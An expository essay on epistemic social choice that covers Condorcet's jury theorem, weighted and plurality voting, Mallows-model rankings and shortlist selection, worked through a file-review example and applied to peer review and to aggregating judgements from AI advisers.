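# Recovering a hidden correct set from noisy votes, and what this means for aggregating AI judgements

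## The problem of recovering a correct set from fallible votes

Epistemic social choice is the branch of voting theory that treats votes as evidence about a fact. It studies how to combine several people's imperfect answers to a question that has an objectively correct answer. The subject goes back to 1785, when the French mathematician Condorcet asked how far one can trust the majority of a jury. His jury theorem is still its best-known result. In most of the work since then, the correct answer has been a single option or a ranking of options. A smaller and more recent literature studies questions whose correct answer is a set, where the task is to find all the items on a list that have some property. *Multi-winner Approval Voting Goes Epistemic* (Allouche, Lang and Yger, 2022) gives as examples the notes in a guitar chord, the football teams visible in a photograph, and the patients most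 likely to survive if given one of a few intensive-care beds.

A correct set is harder to recover than a single correct answer, partly because there are so many possible sets. A list of 20 items has 1,048,576 subsets (counting the empty one), and only one is correct.

### The parts of the problem

Suppose nine reviewers read the same 20 files of a computer program, and each marks the files that seem to contain a defect. The files are the items and the reviewers are the voters. The ground truth is the objectively correct answer, here the set of files that really do contain a defect, so a "correct" item is a defective file. Each reviewer submits an approval ballot, which is the set of items the voter thinks are correct. A ballot can contain any number of items, including none. Allouche and colleagues allow ballots of a size that the ground truth could not have, and they expect a voter with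 no idea of the answer to approve everything.

An aggregation rule turns votes into one output. One such rule lists every file that at least five of the nine reviewers marked. Some rules must return exactly k items, with k fixed in advance. The literature calls such a set a committee, although its members are the items, not the voters.

The remaining part is the noise model, a statement of how probable each possible vote is, given the ground truth. In the example each reviewer is right about any given file with probability 0.8. A defective file gets a reviewer's mark 80% of the time, and a clean file gets one 20% of the time. This probability of judging a given item correctly is the voter's competence. Caragiannis, Kaklamanis and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Approval-Based Multiwinner Voting in Terms of Robustness to Noise*, write the model down for any competence p above one half. If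 there are m items, a particular ballot that is wrong about d of them has probability

p^(m−d) × (1−p)^d.

With 20 files and p = 0.8, a ballot has a 0.8^20, or about 1.2%, chance of being perfect. Each further mistake makes a particular ballot four times less probable, but there are 4,845 ways to make four mistakes and only one way to make none. Four is therefore the most common number of mistakes, occurring in about 22% of ballots.

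When a reviewer has a competence of 0.8, about half of the files they mark can still be false alarms. If four of the 20 files are defective, the reviewer marks on average 3.2 of those four and 3.2 of the 16 clean files.

A single number also describes a reviewer only crudely. Allouche and colleagues use two for each voter, the probability of approving a correct item and the probability of approving an incorrect one. In the running example, these are 0.8 and 0.2 for everybody. A cautious reviewer who marks only blatant defects might have 0.5 and 0.02. If four of 20 files are defective, that reviewer would judge about 88% of the files correctly but miss half of the defective ones.

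### Votes as evidence and votes as preference

All of this assumes that there is a ground truth to recover, which many votes lack. When nine colleagues vote on where to have lunch, the one who votes for the curry house is only expressing a preference. Reviewers voting on whether file 11 contains a defect can be mistaken, because the file either has one or doesn't, whatever they think.

Conitzer and Sandholm (2012), in *Common Voting Rules as Maximum Likelihood Estimators*, describe the two readings in similar terms. If votes express preferences, it makes no sense to model where they came from, and the purpose of voting is to find a compromise that serves the voters' combined welfare. If votes are evidence, they are noisy estimates of a quality the options already had, and the purpose is to infer that quality. The philosopher Joshua Cohen, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's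 *Voting Methods*, sets stricter conditions for a vote to count as evidence. There must be a standard of correctness that does not depend on the outcome of the vote, voters must be expressing beliefs about that standard, and those beliefs must then shift in light of what other people believe. The file reviewers never see one another's ballots, so the aggregation rule makes that adjustment. The requirement about beliefs can fail even where the standard is clear, for instance if a reviewer marks a file to annoy the colleague who wrote it.

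How much the choice of reading matters depends on the number of options. List and Goodin (2001) point out in *Epistemic Democracy* that with two options, people who want the right outcome and people who want a fair procedure can both settle on majority voting. With three or more options, their recommendations differ.

Picking the best papers at a conference is a case where it is hard to know which reading applies. Allouche and colleagues list it among the problems that have a ground truth. The evidence from real conferences is awkward for them. In 2021 the organisers of NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, ran an experiment in which two separate panels of reviewers judged the same 882 submissions. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, report that the panels disagreed about acceptance on 23% of the papers, where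 random decisions at the same acceptance rate would have produced 35%. On the papers that deserved a talk or a special mention they did much worse. One panel chose 29 and the other 25, and only three papers were on both lists. (Two random lists of those lengths would have had slightly less than one paper in common, on average.)

These numbers could arise because some papers really are the best and reviewers are very bad at spotting them, or because the reviewers had different tastes. Beygelzimer and colleagues lean at least partly towards the second explanation. They doubt that anyone can measure the merit of research objectively, and they mention that co-authors who ranked their own joint papers disagreed about a third of the time.

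More data on agreement will not decide the matter. Huang (2026), in *The Review Lottery*, analysed nine years of public reviews from ICLR, another machine-learning conference, and estimated that a paper's quality accounts for between 38% and 58% of the variance in scores. But "quality" in that model is whatever a paper's reviewers have in common. That includes any tastes they share and, as Huang acknowledges, the convergence that happens when they discuss the paper with each other.

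It helps to make the question precise, because an ambiguous question has an ambiguous standard of correctness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) makes this point about elections, where voters may be judging who would best promote the public good or who would best satisfy the citizens. "Which of these papers contain a false proof?" has a correct answer. So does "Which will have the most citations in ten years?", although nobody can look it up yet. "Which are best?" may have no correct answer until somebody defines "best", and the same doubt applies to human ratings of AI systems' answers.

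### What counts as a good output

Even with a clear ground truth, people judge the output by different standards. Exact recovery means that the output set equals the ground-truth set. Item accuracy, which many papers call Hamming accuracy, is the share of items that the output correctly places inside or outside the set.

Sometimes a shortlist that contains the single best item is enough. *A Maximum Likelihood Approach For Selecting Sets of Alternatives* (Procaccia, Reddi and Shah, 2012) takes this goal from EteRNA, an online game whose players propose designs for RNA molecules and vote on them. A laboratory can synthesise only a few of the thousands of designs proposed each week, and the biochemists will use only one. The other designs on the shortlist can be poor, because the laboratory test will show which one is good. Someone choosing a team for a job that needs every member has no such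 test, and wants exactly the top k workers.

To see how far these aims can diverge, suppose files 3, 8, 11 and 17 are defective, but only the defect in file 11 will crash the program. An engineer has time to open at most four files.

| Files in the output | Exact recovery | Item accuracy | Contains file 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 8, 11, 17 | yes | 100% | yes |
| 3, 8, 17 | no | 95% | no |
| 2, 5, 9, 11 | no | 70% | yes |
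| none | no | 80% | no |

The list 3, 8, 17 has only one error in 20, but it omits file 11, so the crash stays in the program. The list 2, 5, 9, 11 has six errors, and the engineer who works through it finds the crash. An empty list classifies 80% of the files correctly, as many as an average reviewer, because most files are clean. The limit of four files matters because a list of all 20 would always include file 11.

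Exact recovery also becomes harder as the list of items grows, even if accuracy on each item stays the same. A procedure that judges each file correctly with probability 0.98, independently of the others, gets every file right in a list of 20 about two-thirds of the time, but in a list of 200 less than 2% of the time.

None of these measures distinguishes a missed defect from a false alarm, though in practice one is usually worse than the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on jury theorems describes a remedy, which is to assign a value to every pair of output and truth and judge an aggregation rule by its average value. A false conviction can then count as a worse error than a false acquittal.

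### From votes to the most likely truth

Given a noise model, the maximum likelihood estimate is the candidate truth that makes the observed votes most probable.

Take a single file and three reviewers of competence 0.8, two of whom mark the file while the third does not. There are two candidate truths. If the file is defective, two reviewers were right and one was wrong, and the probability of these votes is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.128. If the file is clean, two were wrong and one was right, which has probability 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.032. The votes are four times as probable if the file is defective, so "defective" is the maximum likelihood estimate. (One mark and the one missing mark cancel out, and the evidence amounts to that of a single vote.)

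This calculation alone does not show that the file is probably defective, because it gives the probability of the votes given the truth, not the probability of the truth given the votes. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a candidate truth after the votes is proportional to its probability before the votes, multiplied by the probability of the votes if that candidate is true. If the file was as likely to be defective as clean before anyone looked at it, the votes raise the probability of a defect to 0.128 / (0.128 + 0.032), or 80%. Conitzer and Sandholm note that when all candidate truths start out equally probable, the maximum likelihood estimate is also the most probable truth after the votes.

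Otherwise the two can differ. If one file in five is defective, as in the table above, the products are 0.2 × 0.128 and 0.8 × 0.032. Both are 0.0256, so after a two-to-one vote for "defective" the file is equally likely to be defective or clean. If only one file in ten is defective, the probability of a defect after the same vote is about 31%. The better guess is then that the file is clean, even though the majority vote and the maximum likelihood estimate are both "defective". Anyone who knows how common defects are should use that knowledge. Allouche and colleagues include it in their model by giving each item a prior probability of being in the set.

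The same reasoning applies to a whole list, where each candidate truth is a set of files and each vote is a whole ballot. Choosing the most probable set gives the best chance of recovering the correct set exactly, but someone who wants a good shortlist may do better with a different choice.

### When votes are independent

We could multiply 0.8 by 0.8 by 0.2 only because we assumed the reviewers were conditionally independent, which means that once the ground truth is fixed, one reviewer's error doesn't change the probability that another errs.

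Votes can meet this condition and still be correlated. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013), in *Independent Opinions?*, give the example of two competent jurors. If one thinks the defendant is guilty, the defendant is more likely to be guilty, so the other juror is more likely to think so too. Their opinions are correlated because both respond to the same fact, as they should.

In the file-review example, suppose one file in five is defective. The chance that the second reviewer marks a given file is 32%, but it rises to 50% once we learn that the first reviewer marked it. If we already know the file is defective, the second reviewer marks it with probability 80% whether or not the first did, because the first vote was informative only as evidence of a defect. Nine reviewers can therefore agree on nearly every file and still be independent given whether each file is defective.

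The assumption fails when something other than the truth influences several voters at once. Dietrich and Spiekermann imagine that sunny weather makes all the jurors more lenient. Even if we know that the defendant is guilty, one vote to acquit is then evidence that it is sunny, and so that other jurors will vote to acquit too. Similarly, the reviewers might all be influenced by a misleading comment at the top of file 11 that the code below is safe, even if they work in separate rooms.

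Calculations for a whole ballot, such as the 1.2% chance of a perfect one, also require that, given the truth, a voter's judgement of one item is independent of their judgement of another. Allouche and colleagues state this as a separate assumption. A reviewer who is tired for an afternoon and misses defects in six files in a row violates it, even without influencing the other eight reviewers.

We need some restriction of this kind to choose between aggregation rules by maximum likelihood. Conitzer and Sandholm show that without independence between voters, one can defend any voting rule as a maximum likelihood estimate, because for any rule one can construct a noise model in which the collections of votes that would lead to a wrong answer have probability zero.

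## Condorcet's jury theorem and other wisdom-of-crowds results

Under conditional independence, the simplest case is a single question with two possible answers, such as whether file 11 contains a defect. Condorcet's jury theorem is about this case and has four premises.

- Exactly one of the two answers is correct.
- The voters are conditionally independent.
- Every voter has the same competence p, whichever answer is correct, and p is greater than one half.
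- The group adopts the answer that more than half of its members give.

Two conclusions follow. Among groups with an odd number of voters, a larger group is more likely to be right than a smaller one. And as the number of voters grows without limit, the probability that the majority is right tends to 1. It helps to keep these apart, because the second can survive changes to the premises that destroy the first. (Odd numbers avoid ties. If a coin settles ties, an even group is exactly as reliable as a group with one voter fewer.)

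*Thirteen Theorems in Search of the Truth* (Grofman, Owen and Feld, 1983) adds the premise that the two answers are equally probable beforehand. The theorem doesn't need this premise if voters' accuracy doesn't depend on which answer is correct, but the premise does affect whether majority voting is the best way to combine the votes.

The probability that a majority of n voters is right is the sum, over every h from (n+1)/2 to n, of

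C(n, h) × p^h × (1−p)^(n−h),

where C(n, h) is the number of ways to choose which h voters are right. With three reviewers of competence 0.8, all three are right with probability 0.512 and exactly two with probability 0.384, so the majority is right with probability 0.896. Other cases come out as follows.

| Voters | p = 0.4 | p = 0.51 | p = 0.6 | p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.400 | 0.510 | 0.600 | 0.800 |
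| 3 | 0.352 | 0.515 | 0.648 | 0.896 |
| 9 | 0.267 | 0.525 | 0.733 | 0.980 |
| 51 | 0.074 | 0.557 | 0.926 | above 0.999 |
| 101 | 0.021 | 0.580 | 0.979 | above 0.999 |

The speed of convergence depends on how far each voter's probability of being right exceeds 0.5. At 0.6 a hundred voters are plenty, but at 0.51 the majority is right only 74% of the time even with 1,001 voters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the convergence as fast even for voters who are only slightly competent, which holds at 0.6 but not at 0.51.

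### Why the theorem holds, and when it reverses

To see why larger groups do better, add two voters to an odd group of n. The newcomers can change the result only if a single vote separated the two sides and both newcomers join the smaller side. They rescue a group that was wrong by one vote if they are both right, and they spoil a group that was right by one vote if they are both wrong. Subtracting the second probability from the first, the group's reliability changes by

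C(n, (n+1)/2) × [p(1−p)]^((n+1)/2) × (2p − 1).

The last factor determines the sign, which is positive exactly when p is above one half. With reviewers of competence 0.8, going from one to three adds 0.096 to the probability that the majority is correct, while going from nine to eleven adds only 0.008.

The limit follows from the law of large numbers. The share of voters who are right is an average of n independent quantities, each equal to 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, so it has mean p and variance p(1−p)/n. For the majority to be wrong, this share must fall short of its mean by at least p − 1/2. Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a quantity strays far from its mean, puts the probability of that at no more than

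p(1−p) / [n × (p − 1/2)²].

This bound tends to 0 as n grows, which is enough to prove the limit. The bound is crude, though. For nine reviewers, each with accuracy 0.8, it allows an error rate of 20%, about ten times the true rate.

If p is below one half, both arguments give the opposite result. Each extra pair of voters lowers the probability of a correct majority, which tends to 0, as in the first column of the table. If p is exactly one half, that probability is one half for a group of any size.

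Competence has to exceed one half under each possible truth, not only on average, so it is easy to miss that the condition fails. If reviewers mark 40% of defective files and 2% of clean ones, and one file in five is defective, each reviewer judges 86% of the files correctly. But a majority of nine such reviewers finds a given defective file only 27% of the time, and a majority of 101 finds it 2% of the time. The reviewers' marks contain plenty of information about where the defects are, but majority voting is the wrong way to extract it.

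The theorem's assumption of equal competence matters too. If a reviewer of competence 0.9 adds two colleagues of competence 0.6 and follows the majority, their accuracy falls from 90% to 79%. So "larger is better" can fail when newcomers are worse than the existing members. The limit result, that the majority's reliability approaches certainty as the group grows, is more robust. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it still holds if everyone's competence stays above one half by some fixed amount, but if each newcomer is closer to a coin toss than the last, the group's reliability can sink towards one half. Grofman and colleagues report that an average competence above one half is enough for very large groups, but it is not always enough for small ones. If one voter is always right and two have competence 0.28, the average is 0.52, but the majority is right only 48% of the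 time.

### Weighting unequal voters

If voters differ in competence, and somebody knows by how much, there is a better rule than counting heads. It comes straight out of maximum likelihood. Suppose voter i has competence p_i under both truths. A mark from this voter is p_i/(1−p_i) times as probable if the file is defective as if it is clean, and a missing mark is the same factor in favour of "clean". Because the voters are conditionally independent, the factors multiply. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, in which each voter has the weight

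w_i = log( p_i / (1−p_i) ).

If the file was equally likely to be defective or clean before the vote, it is more likely to be defective afterwards when the voters who marked it have more total weight than those who didn't. No other rule is right more often than choosing the answer with more total weight, because any rule that departs from this one must sometimes choose the less probable answer. The usual references for this result are Nitzan and Paroush (1982), *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*, and Shapley and Grofman (1984), *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*.

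In natural logarithms, a voter of competence 0.9 has weight 2.20 and one of competence 0.6 has weight 0.41, so the better voter should outvote five of the others but not six. With one voter at 0.9 and four at 0.6, a simple majority is right 79% of the time, so the group would do better to follow the best voter alone, who is right 90% of the time. A voter at 0.5 gets zero weight. A voter at 0.2 gets a negative weight, and is as useful as one at 0.8 if the group knows to reverse the vote.

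Letting the most competent voter decide alone is not always optimal either. Shapley and Grofman consider five people with competences 0.9, 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6. Either of the two experts alone is right 90% of the time, and a simple majority of all five is right 87.7% of the time. Under the optimal weights, the experts decide when they agree, and a majority of the other three decides when they don't. The group is then right 92.7% of the time.

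Small changes in competence can also redistribute power in odd-looking ways. In a group with competences 0.55, 0.60 and 0.70, the last voter outweighs the other two together and should simply decide. If the weakest member improves to 0.65, the best rule becomes a simple majority. Shapley and Grofman point out that the weights explain this without any mystery. Only the improved voter's weight has changed, since a voter's weight depends on that voter's competence and on nothing else about the group. (The weights they print are base-10 logarithms, though they label them as natural ones. Only the ratios matter, so their examples are unaffected.)

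When one answer is more probable than the other beforehand, the prior odds enter the sum like one more vote. If one file in five is defective, the odds of 4 to 1 against a defect have the same weight as a "clean" vote from a reviewer of competence 0.8. This is why the two-to-one vote in the previous section left the question open.

How much optimal weighting helps depends on the group. Shapley and Grofman suspect that in large groups a simple majority is often nearly as good. Optimal weighting also requires knowing each voter's competence or estimating it, sometimes from the votes alone.

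### More than two options

With three or more options, a voter can be wrong most of the time and still help the group find the correct one. List and Goodin prove a version of the jury theorem for plurality voting, where each person votes for one option and the option with the most votes wins. They assume that each voter is more likely to vote for the correct option than for any particular wrong one, instead of assuming that each voter is right more than half the time. The correct option is then more likely to win than any other, and its probability of winning tends to 1 as the number of voters grows.

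As before, when the group is large, each option's share of the vote settles near the probability that a voter chooses it, and this probability is highest for the correct option. For a finite group, the proof pairs each vote count in which a wrong option wins with the count in which that option and the correct one swap totals. The swapped count is always more probable, so the correct option is more likely to win than any wrong option.

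Even if each voter is more likely to choose the correct option than any other, the group may need to be large before that option reliably wins. If voters choose the correct option with probability 0.40 and two wrong ones with probabilities 0.35 and 0.25, the correct option wins outright in 41% of groups of 11, 61% of groups of 51, and 97% of groups of 1,001. The group's accuracy depends on the gap between the correct option and its closest rival. When 51 voters each choose correctly with probability 0.51, the group is right 55.7% of the time if there is one wrong option, because all the mistaken votes go to it. If two wrong options split those votes almost equally, the group is right 97.2% of the time. If voters are more likely to choose one particular wrong option than the correct one, a large group will almost certainly elect a wrong option.

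List and Goodin also compare plurality voting with rules that use each voter's full ranking of the options, and conclude that in reasonably large electorates any standard rule is about as good as any other. Their own figures show somewhat larger differences than this suggests. With 51 voters, each with a 0.40 probability of choosing the correct option and 0.30 for each of two others, plurality voting finds the correct option 67% of the time. The Coombs rule, which repeatedly removes the option that most voters rank last, finds it 78% of the time. This comparison depends on how voters rank the options below their first choice, and List and Goodin offer their assumption about this only as an illustration.

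In principle, the many-option theorem covers hidden sets if each possible set of defective files is treated as an option and each reviewer's whole ballot as a vote for one of them. With 20 files and competence 0.8, the correct set is the most likely single ballot, at 1.2%, so a plurality of ballots will find it given enough reviewers. But for it to win outright among nine reviewers, at least two would have to submit perfect ballots, which happens less than 0.5% of the time. Taking the nine reviewers' majority on each file separately gets all 20 files right about 67% of the time. The theorem holds for both procedures, which differ only in how many voters they need. Voting on whole ballots needs more because it discards the 19 correct judgements in a ballot with one error.

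### Averaging numerical estimates

Some questions call for a number, such as how many hours it will take to repair the program, and there the natural way to combine answers is to average them. A well-known identity, often called the diversity prediction theorem, relates the error of the average to the errors of the individuals. Let the truth be t, the estimates x_1 to x_n, and their average m. Each individual error splits into two parts:

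x_i − t = (x_i − m) + (m − t).

Square both sides and average over the n people. The cross term is 2(m − t) times the average of (x_i − m), which is zero because deviations from an average cancel. What remains, after rearranging, is

(m − t)² = average of (x_i − t)² − average of (x_i − m)².

The squared error of a crowd's average estimate equals the average squared error of its members minus the variance of their estimates. Suppose a repair will take 40 hours and three people guess 30, 39 and 60. Their average guess is 43, which has a squared error of 9. The individual squared errors are 100, 1 and 400, which average 167, and subtracting the variance of 158 gives the same 9.

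Unlike the jury theorem, this result needs no assumption about competence or independence, because it is only algebra, but it also guarantees much less. The spread can't be negative, so the crowd's squared error is never larger than the average of its members' squared errors. The crowd can easily be worse than its best member, as in this example, where the guess of 39 is closer than the average. It can also be badly wrong when its members share a bias. Guesses of 50, 60 and 70 average 60, which is 20 hours too high, and adding more people with the same bias would not help.

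The identity doesn't justify seeking diversity for its own sake, because a change that increases the spread can increase the average squared error by more. Replacing the guess of 39 with one of 90 raises the spread from 158 to 600, but it raises the average squared error from 167 to 1,000, so the crowd's own squared error rises from 9 to 400. *The Composition of Optimally Wise Crowds* studies forecasters whose errors may be biased and correlated, and finds that in large groups the best composition trades diversity off against individual accuracy. An unusual forecaster is worth including if their errors offset those of the others by enough to make up for how large they are.

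### What a vote margin shows

The jury theorem gives the reliability of a panel before it votes. Once the votes are in, we know more. Suppose that all voters have competence p, that both answers were equally probable beforehand, and that one answer leads by d votes. Opposing votes cancel in pairs, as in the earlier two-to-one example, which leaves d votes that each multiply the odds by p/(1−p). The majority is therefore right with probability

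1 / (1 + ((1−p)/p)^d).

For a given margin of votes, the probability that the majority is right does not depend on the size of the panel. With reviewers of competence 0.8, a vote of five to four gives the same 80% probability as a vote of two to one, and a vote of seven to two gives 99.9%. The figure of 0.980 for nine reviewers is an average over all possible margins.

Condorcet knew this formula. List (2004), in *On the Significance of the Absolute Margin*, extends it to unequal prior probabilities and discusses its strange consequences. A jury of 12 that votes unanimously to convict has a margin of 12. A jury of 1,000 that splits 507 to 493 has a margin of 14, so its vote is slightly better evidence of guilt. At a competence of 0.6, the probabilities of guilt are 99.2% and 99.7%. List infers that a court that requires a special majority to be sure of its verdicts should specify a margin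 rather than the usual proportion, such as ten out of twelve, because the same proportion of a larger jury is far stronger evidence.

Few people would trust the 507 jurors over the unanimous 12, and there are two good reasons to hesitate. The first is that the cancelling of opposing votes depends on voters being equally accurate whichever answer is true, as List acknowledges. The cautious reviewers from earlier mark half of the defective files and 2% of the clean ones, so a mark from one of them multiplies the odds of a defect by 25, while a missing mark only roughly halves them. If one of these reviewers marks a file and another doesn't, the margin is zero, but the evidence still favours a defect by about 13 to 1.

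The other reason is that we rarely know p, and the votes themselves are evidence about it. Romeijn and Atkinson (2009), in *A Condorcet Jury Theorem for Unknown Juror Competence*, compare a jury that votes 10 to 0 with one that votes 56 to 44. The formula favours the larger jury because its margin is 12 votes rather than 10. But a near-even split among 100 people suggests that the case was hard and that each of them was little better than chance, whereas a unanimous vote among ten suggests that it was easy. Romeijn and Atkinson start with a uniform prior on competence between one half and 1 and update it on the votes. In their model, the unanimous ten are right with probability above 99.9% and the divided hundred with probability of about 88%, and a verdict with a fixed margin becomes less reliable as the jury grows.

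These results don't contradict each other. If p is known, for instance from a long track record, only the margin matters, and a 507 to 493 split among voters of competence 0.6 is just a very unlikely event. If p is a guess, the proportion matters too, and this situation seems much more common.

### Reliable panels that look divided

Someone who consults several advisers usually sees how they voted, and may take disagreement as a sign that something has gone wrong. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, work out how often this will happen when nothing has. They keep all of Condorcet's premises and call a panel visibly split if there are at least two votes on each side. The probability of a split among n advisers is

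1 − (1−p)^(n−1) × (np + 1 − p) − p^(n−1) × (n(1−p) + p).

The two subtracted terms are the probabilities that at most one adviser is right and that at most one is wrong. By the formula, nine reviewers of competence 0.8 visibly disagree on 56% of the files, even though their majority is right on 98% of them. With 20 advisers of competence 0.9, the majority is right more than 99.999% of the time, but the panel still visibly disagrees 61% of the time.

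As a panel grows, a correct majority and a visible split both become nearly certain, at rates that depend on the advisers' competence, p. Each added adviser multiplies the chance of a wrong majority by roughly the square root of 4p(1−p), and the chance of near-unanimity by roughly p. These factors are equal when 4p(1−p) = p², which gives p = 0.8. If p is at least 0.8, a correct majority is more probable than a split at every panel size. If p is lower, a split eventually becomes more probable. Sasahara and colleagues report that this first happens at 6 advisers for a competence of 0.6, 14 for 0.7 and 32 for 0.75.

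The value 0.8 is mathematically clean, but it is hard to say what an adviser's client should do with it. Most splits have a correct majority, but the paper suggests that frequent splits might still lead people to distrust good advice. It leaves this to be tested.

The client learns more from the margin than from knowing only that the advisers split. With 14 advisers of competence 0.7, the majority is right with probability 0.938 before anyone sees the vote. After an 8 to 6 vote the probability is 0.845, so the client is right to be somewhat less confident. After a 12 to 2 vote, which is also a split, the probability is above 0.999.

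In all of these figures, p is the competence on the question at hand, and an average over many questions can't replace it. Sasahara and colleagues compare two sets of questions, each with an average adviser competence of 0.7. If every question is equally hard, the majority vote of 14 advisers is right 93.8% of the time, as above. If competence is 0.51 on half of the questions and 0.89 on the other half, the majority is right only 76% of the time, because voting adds little on the hard half and the easy half had less room to improve.

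The same point applies when someone asks one AI model the same question many times and takes the most common answer. If the settings stay fixed and each answer is a fresh random draw, the draws are independent, and the theorem holds exactly for a question with two possible answers. But p is then the model's chance of answering that particular question correctly. If p is below one half, taking more samples makes the majority more likely to be wrong. This can't be detected from how often the answers split, because the formula for that frequency has the same value at p and at 1 − p.

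## Choosing the best k options when the truth is a ranking

The jury theorem and its extensions assume there is one correct option. Often a group wants the best few, such as the two policies that would reduce crime most per dollar. The ground truth is then a ranking of all the options, and the correct committee is the top k options in that ranking. If voters also submit rankings, each vote is a noisy copy of the true ranking, and the noise model must assign a probability to each ranking a voter might submit.

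### The Mallows model

The usual noise model for rankings goes back to Condorcet but is now named after the statistician C. L. Mallows. Each voter compares every pair of options separately and gets each comparison right with probability p > 1/2. If the results form a cycle (a over b, b over c, c over a), the voter discards them all and starts again.

With m options there are m(m−1)/2 pairs. A vote that orders d of them wrongly has probability

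φ^d / Z, where φ = (1−p)/p,

and Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each further wrongly ordered pair therefore multiplies the probability of a vote by φ, which is less than 1. The number d is the Kendall tau distance between the vote and the true ranking.

With three options and p = 0.6, φ is 2/3. A voter submits the true ranking 28% of the time and its reverse 8% of the time. Because of the restarts, a voter's accuracy on a pair of options is exactly p only when the two are neighbours in the true ranking. Here, the voter orders the best and worst options correctly 66% of the time.

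Elkind and Shah (*Electing the Most Probable Without Eliminating the Irrational*, 2014) call the model somewhat unrealistic and say people use it partly because a single number controls the noise.

### The likeliest ranking and the likeliest best option

If the votes are conditionally independent, their probabilities multiply and the exponents of φ add, so a ranking's likelihood depends only on the total number of pairwise disagreements between it and the votes. The maximum likelihood estimate is the ranking with the fewest disagreements, whatever the value of p. This is the Kemeny rule, which John Kemeny proposed in 1959 as a way of finding a compromise. Young showed in *Condorcet's Theory of Voting* (1988) that it also solves Condorcet's problem of finding the most likely ranking.

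The option at the top of the likeliest ranking may not be the option most likely to be best, because the probability that an option is best is the sum of the probabilities of all the rankings that put it first. Young found that when p is close to one half, the option most likely to be best is the winner under the Borda count, a rule that Condorcet despised. Jean-Charles de Borda presented the rule to the French Academy of Sciences in 1770. It gives an option one point each time a voter ranks it above another option.

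*Optimal Group Decisions* (Young, 1994) reproduces Condorcet's own counterexample to Borda, which shows how the two can differ. In it, 81 voters rank three candidates. Peter beats Paul by 41 votes to 40 and beats Jack by 60 to 21, while Paul beats Jack by 69 to 12. The Borda count elects Paul, with 109 points to Peter's 101. Condorcet thought this absurd, since a majority prefers Peter to Paul and the comparisons with Jack should be irrelevant.

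Under the Mallows model, they are relevant if the voters are unreliable enough. The ranking Peter, Paul, Jack agrees with 170 of the voters' pairwise judgements and Paul, Peter, Jack agrees with 169, so there is almost nothing to choose between them. But Paul, Jack, Peter agrees with 130 and Peter, Jack, Paul with only 113. If p is below about 0.515, these less likely rankings still have enough probability to make Paul the likeliest best candidate. Above that, Peter's one-vote lead decides. (Elkind and Shah remark in passing that the Borda and Kemeny winners always coincide when there are three options, which this example refutes.)

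Elkind and Shah also say that Young's calculation for the best option appears to be flawed, because it treats a voter's comparisons as independent even though voters must discard any set of comparisons that forms a cycle. They credit Procaccia and colleagues with correcting and extending it.

One can also start with a voting rule and look for a noise model that justifies it. Conitzer and Sandholm did this for common rules, requiring votes to be independent and to follow the same distribution. Under any such model, if the same outcome is the most likely given each of two groups' votes, it is also the most likely given all the votes together, because the probabilities multiply. The single transferable vote, which repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first places, fails this test as a way of estimating the best option. In their example, two groups of 13 voters each elect a, but a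 is eliminated first when the groups vote together.

Several other rules qualify as estimators of neither the best option nor the ranking. The Borda count and every other rule that gives points for positions qualify as estimators of both. This is a weak recommendation because Conitzer and Sandholm constructed the noise models to fit the rules and leave open how reasonable those models are.

### Three goals for a shortlist

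Procaccia and colleagues extend the question from one option to k. They distinguish three goals:

- The shortlist contains the best option, as in the search for a good RNA design.
- The shortlist is exactly the top k, as when picking a team.
- The shortlist is the top k in the correct order, as in a page of search results.

If all rankings are equally probable before the votes are seen, each goal has an optimal rule. For the first goal, the rule scores each option by the total probability, given the votes, of the rankings that put it first, and selects the k options with the highest scores. For the second, it selects the committee with the highest total probability over the rankings whose top k options are that committee. For the third, it selects the ordered list with the highest total probability over the rankings that begin with that list. When k = 1, the three goals are identical.

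Majority votes between pairs of options can conflict, as in an example with 60 voters from Condorcet's *Essay* of 1785. In Young's version, the voters judge whether hiring more police (a), lengthening prison sentences (b) or training ex-convicts (c) would reduce crime most per dollar. Twenty-three voters rank the options a, b, c; 17 rank them b, c, a; 2 choose b, a, c; 10 choose c, a, b; and 8 choose c, b, a. The majorities form a cycle, since 33 voters put a above b, 42 put b above c, and 35 put c above a.

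| Candidate ranking | Pairwise judgements that agree with it | Top two |
|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | 100 | {a, b} |
| a, c, b | 76 | {a, c} |
| b, a, c | 94 | {a, b} |
| b, c, a | 104 | {b, c} |
| c, a, b | 86 | {a, c} |
| c, b, a | 80 | {b, c} |

The Kemeny ranking is b, c, a. The Borda scores are 69 for b, 58 for a and 53 for c, which gives the order b, a, c. Both rules put b first, and for every p above one half, b is the option most likely to be best. But the top two are b and c under Kemeny, and b and a under Borda.

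The likelihood of each ranking is proportional to x raised to the number in the table, where x = p/(1−p), so {a, b} has weight x^100 + x^94 and {b, c} has weight x^104 + x^80. The two weights are equal when p is about 0.522. Below that, the likeliest top two are {a, b}, because two fairly well-supported rankings contribute. Above it, the likeliest top two are {b, c}, because the single ranking b, c, a has so much weight.

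| p | Top two are {a, b} | Top two are {b, c} | Best option is in {a, b} | Best option is in {b, c} |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 40.9% | 37.2% | 76.6% | 68.3% |
| 0.52 | 44.1% | 43.0% | 85.6% | 68.8% |
| 0.53 | 43.3% | 49.7% | 92.0% | 69.3% |
| 0.55 | 35.9% | 62.2% | 97.8% | 72.1% |
| 0.60 | 17.7% | 82.3% | 99.9% | 83.7% |

The last two columns cover the first goal, for which {a, b} is the better shortlist at every p. At p = 0.55, a city that will try out two policies and keep the better one should choose police and sentences, while a city that wants the two best policies should choose sentences and training. The choices differ because a is probably either the worst option (the ranking b, c, a has a probability of 62%) or the best (a, b, c has 28%). Including such an option makes sense if a later test will pick the winner, but is risky if every option chosen has to be good.

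For the third goal, the most likely ordered pair is always b, c, because the first two places determine the whole ranking when there are three options. At p = 0.51, the most likely ordered pair therefore does not contain the same two options as the most likely unordered pair.

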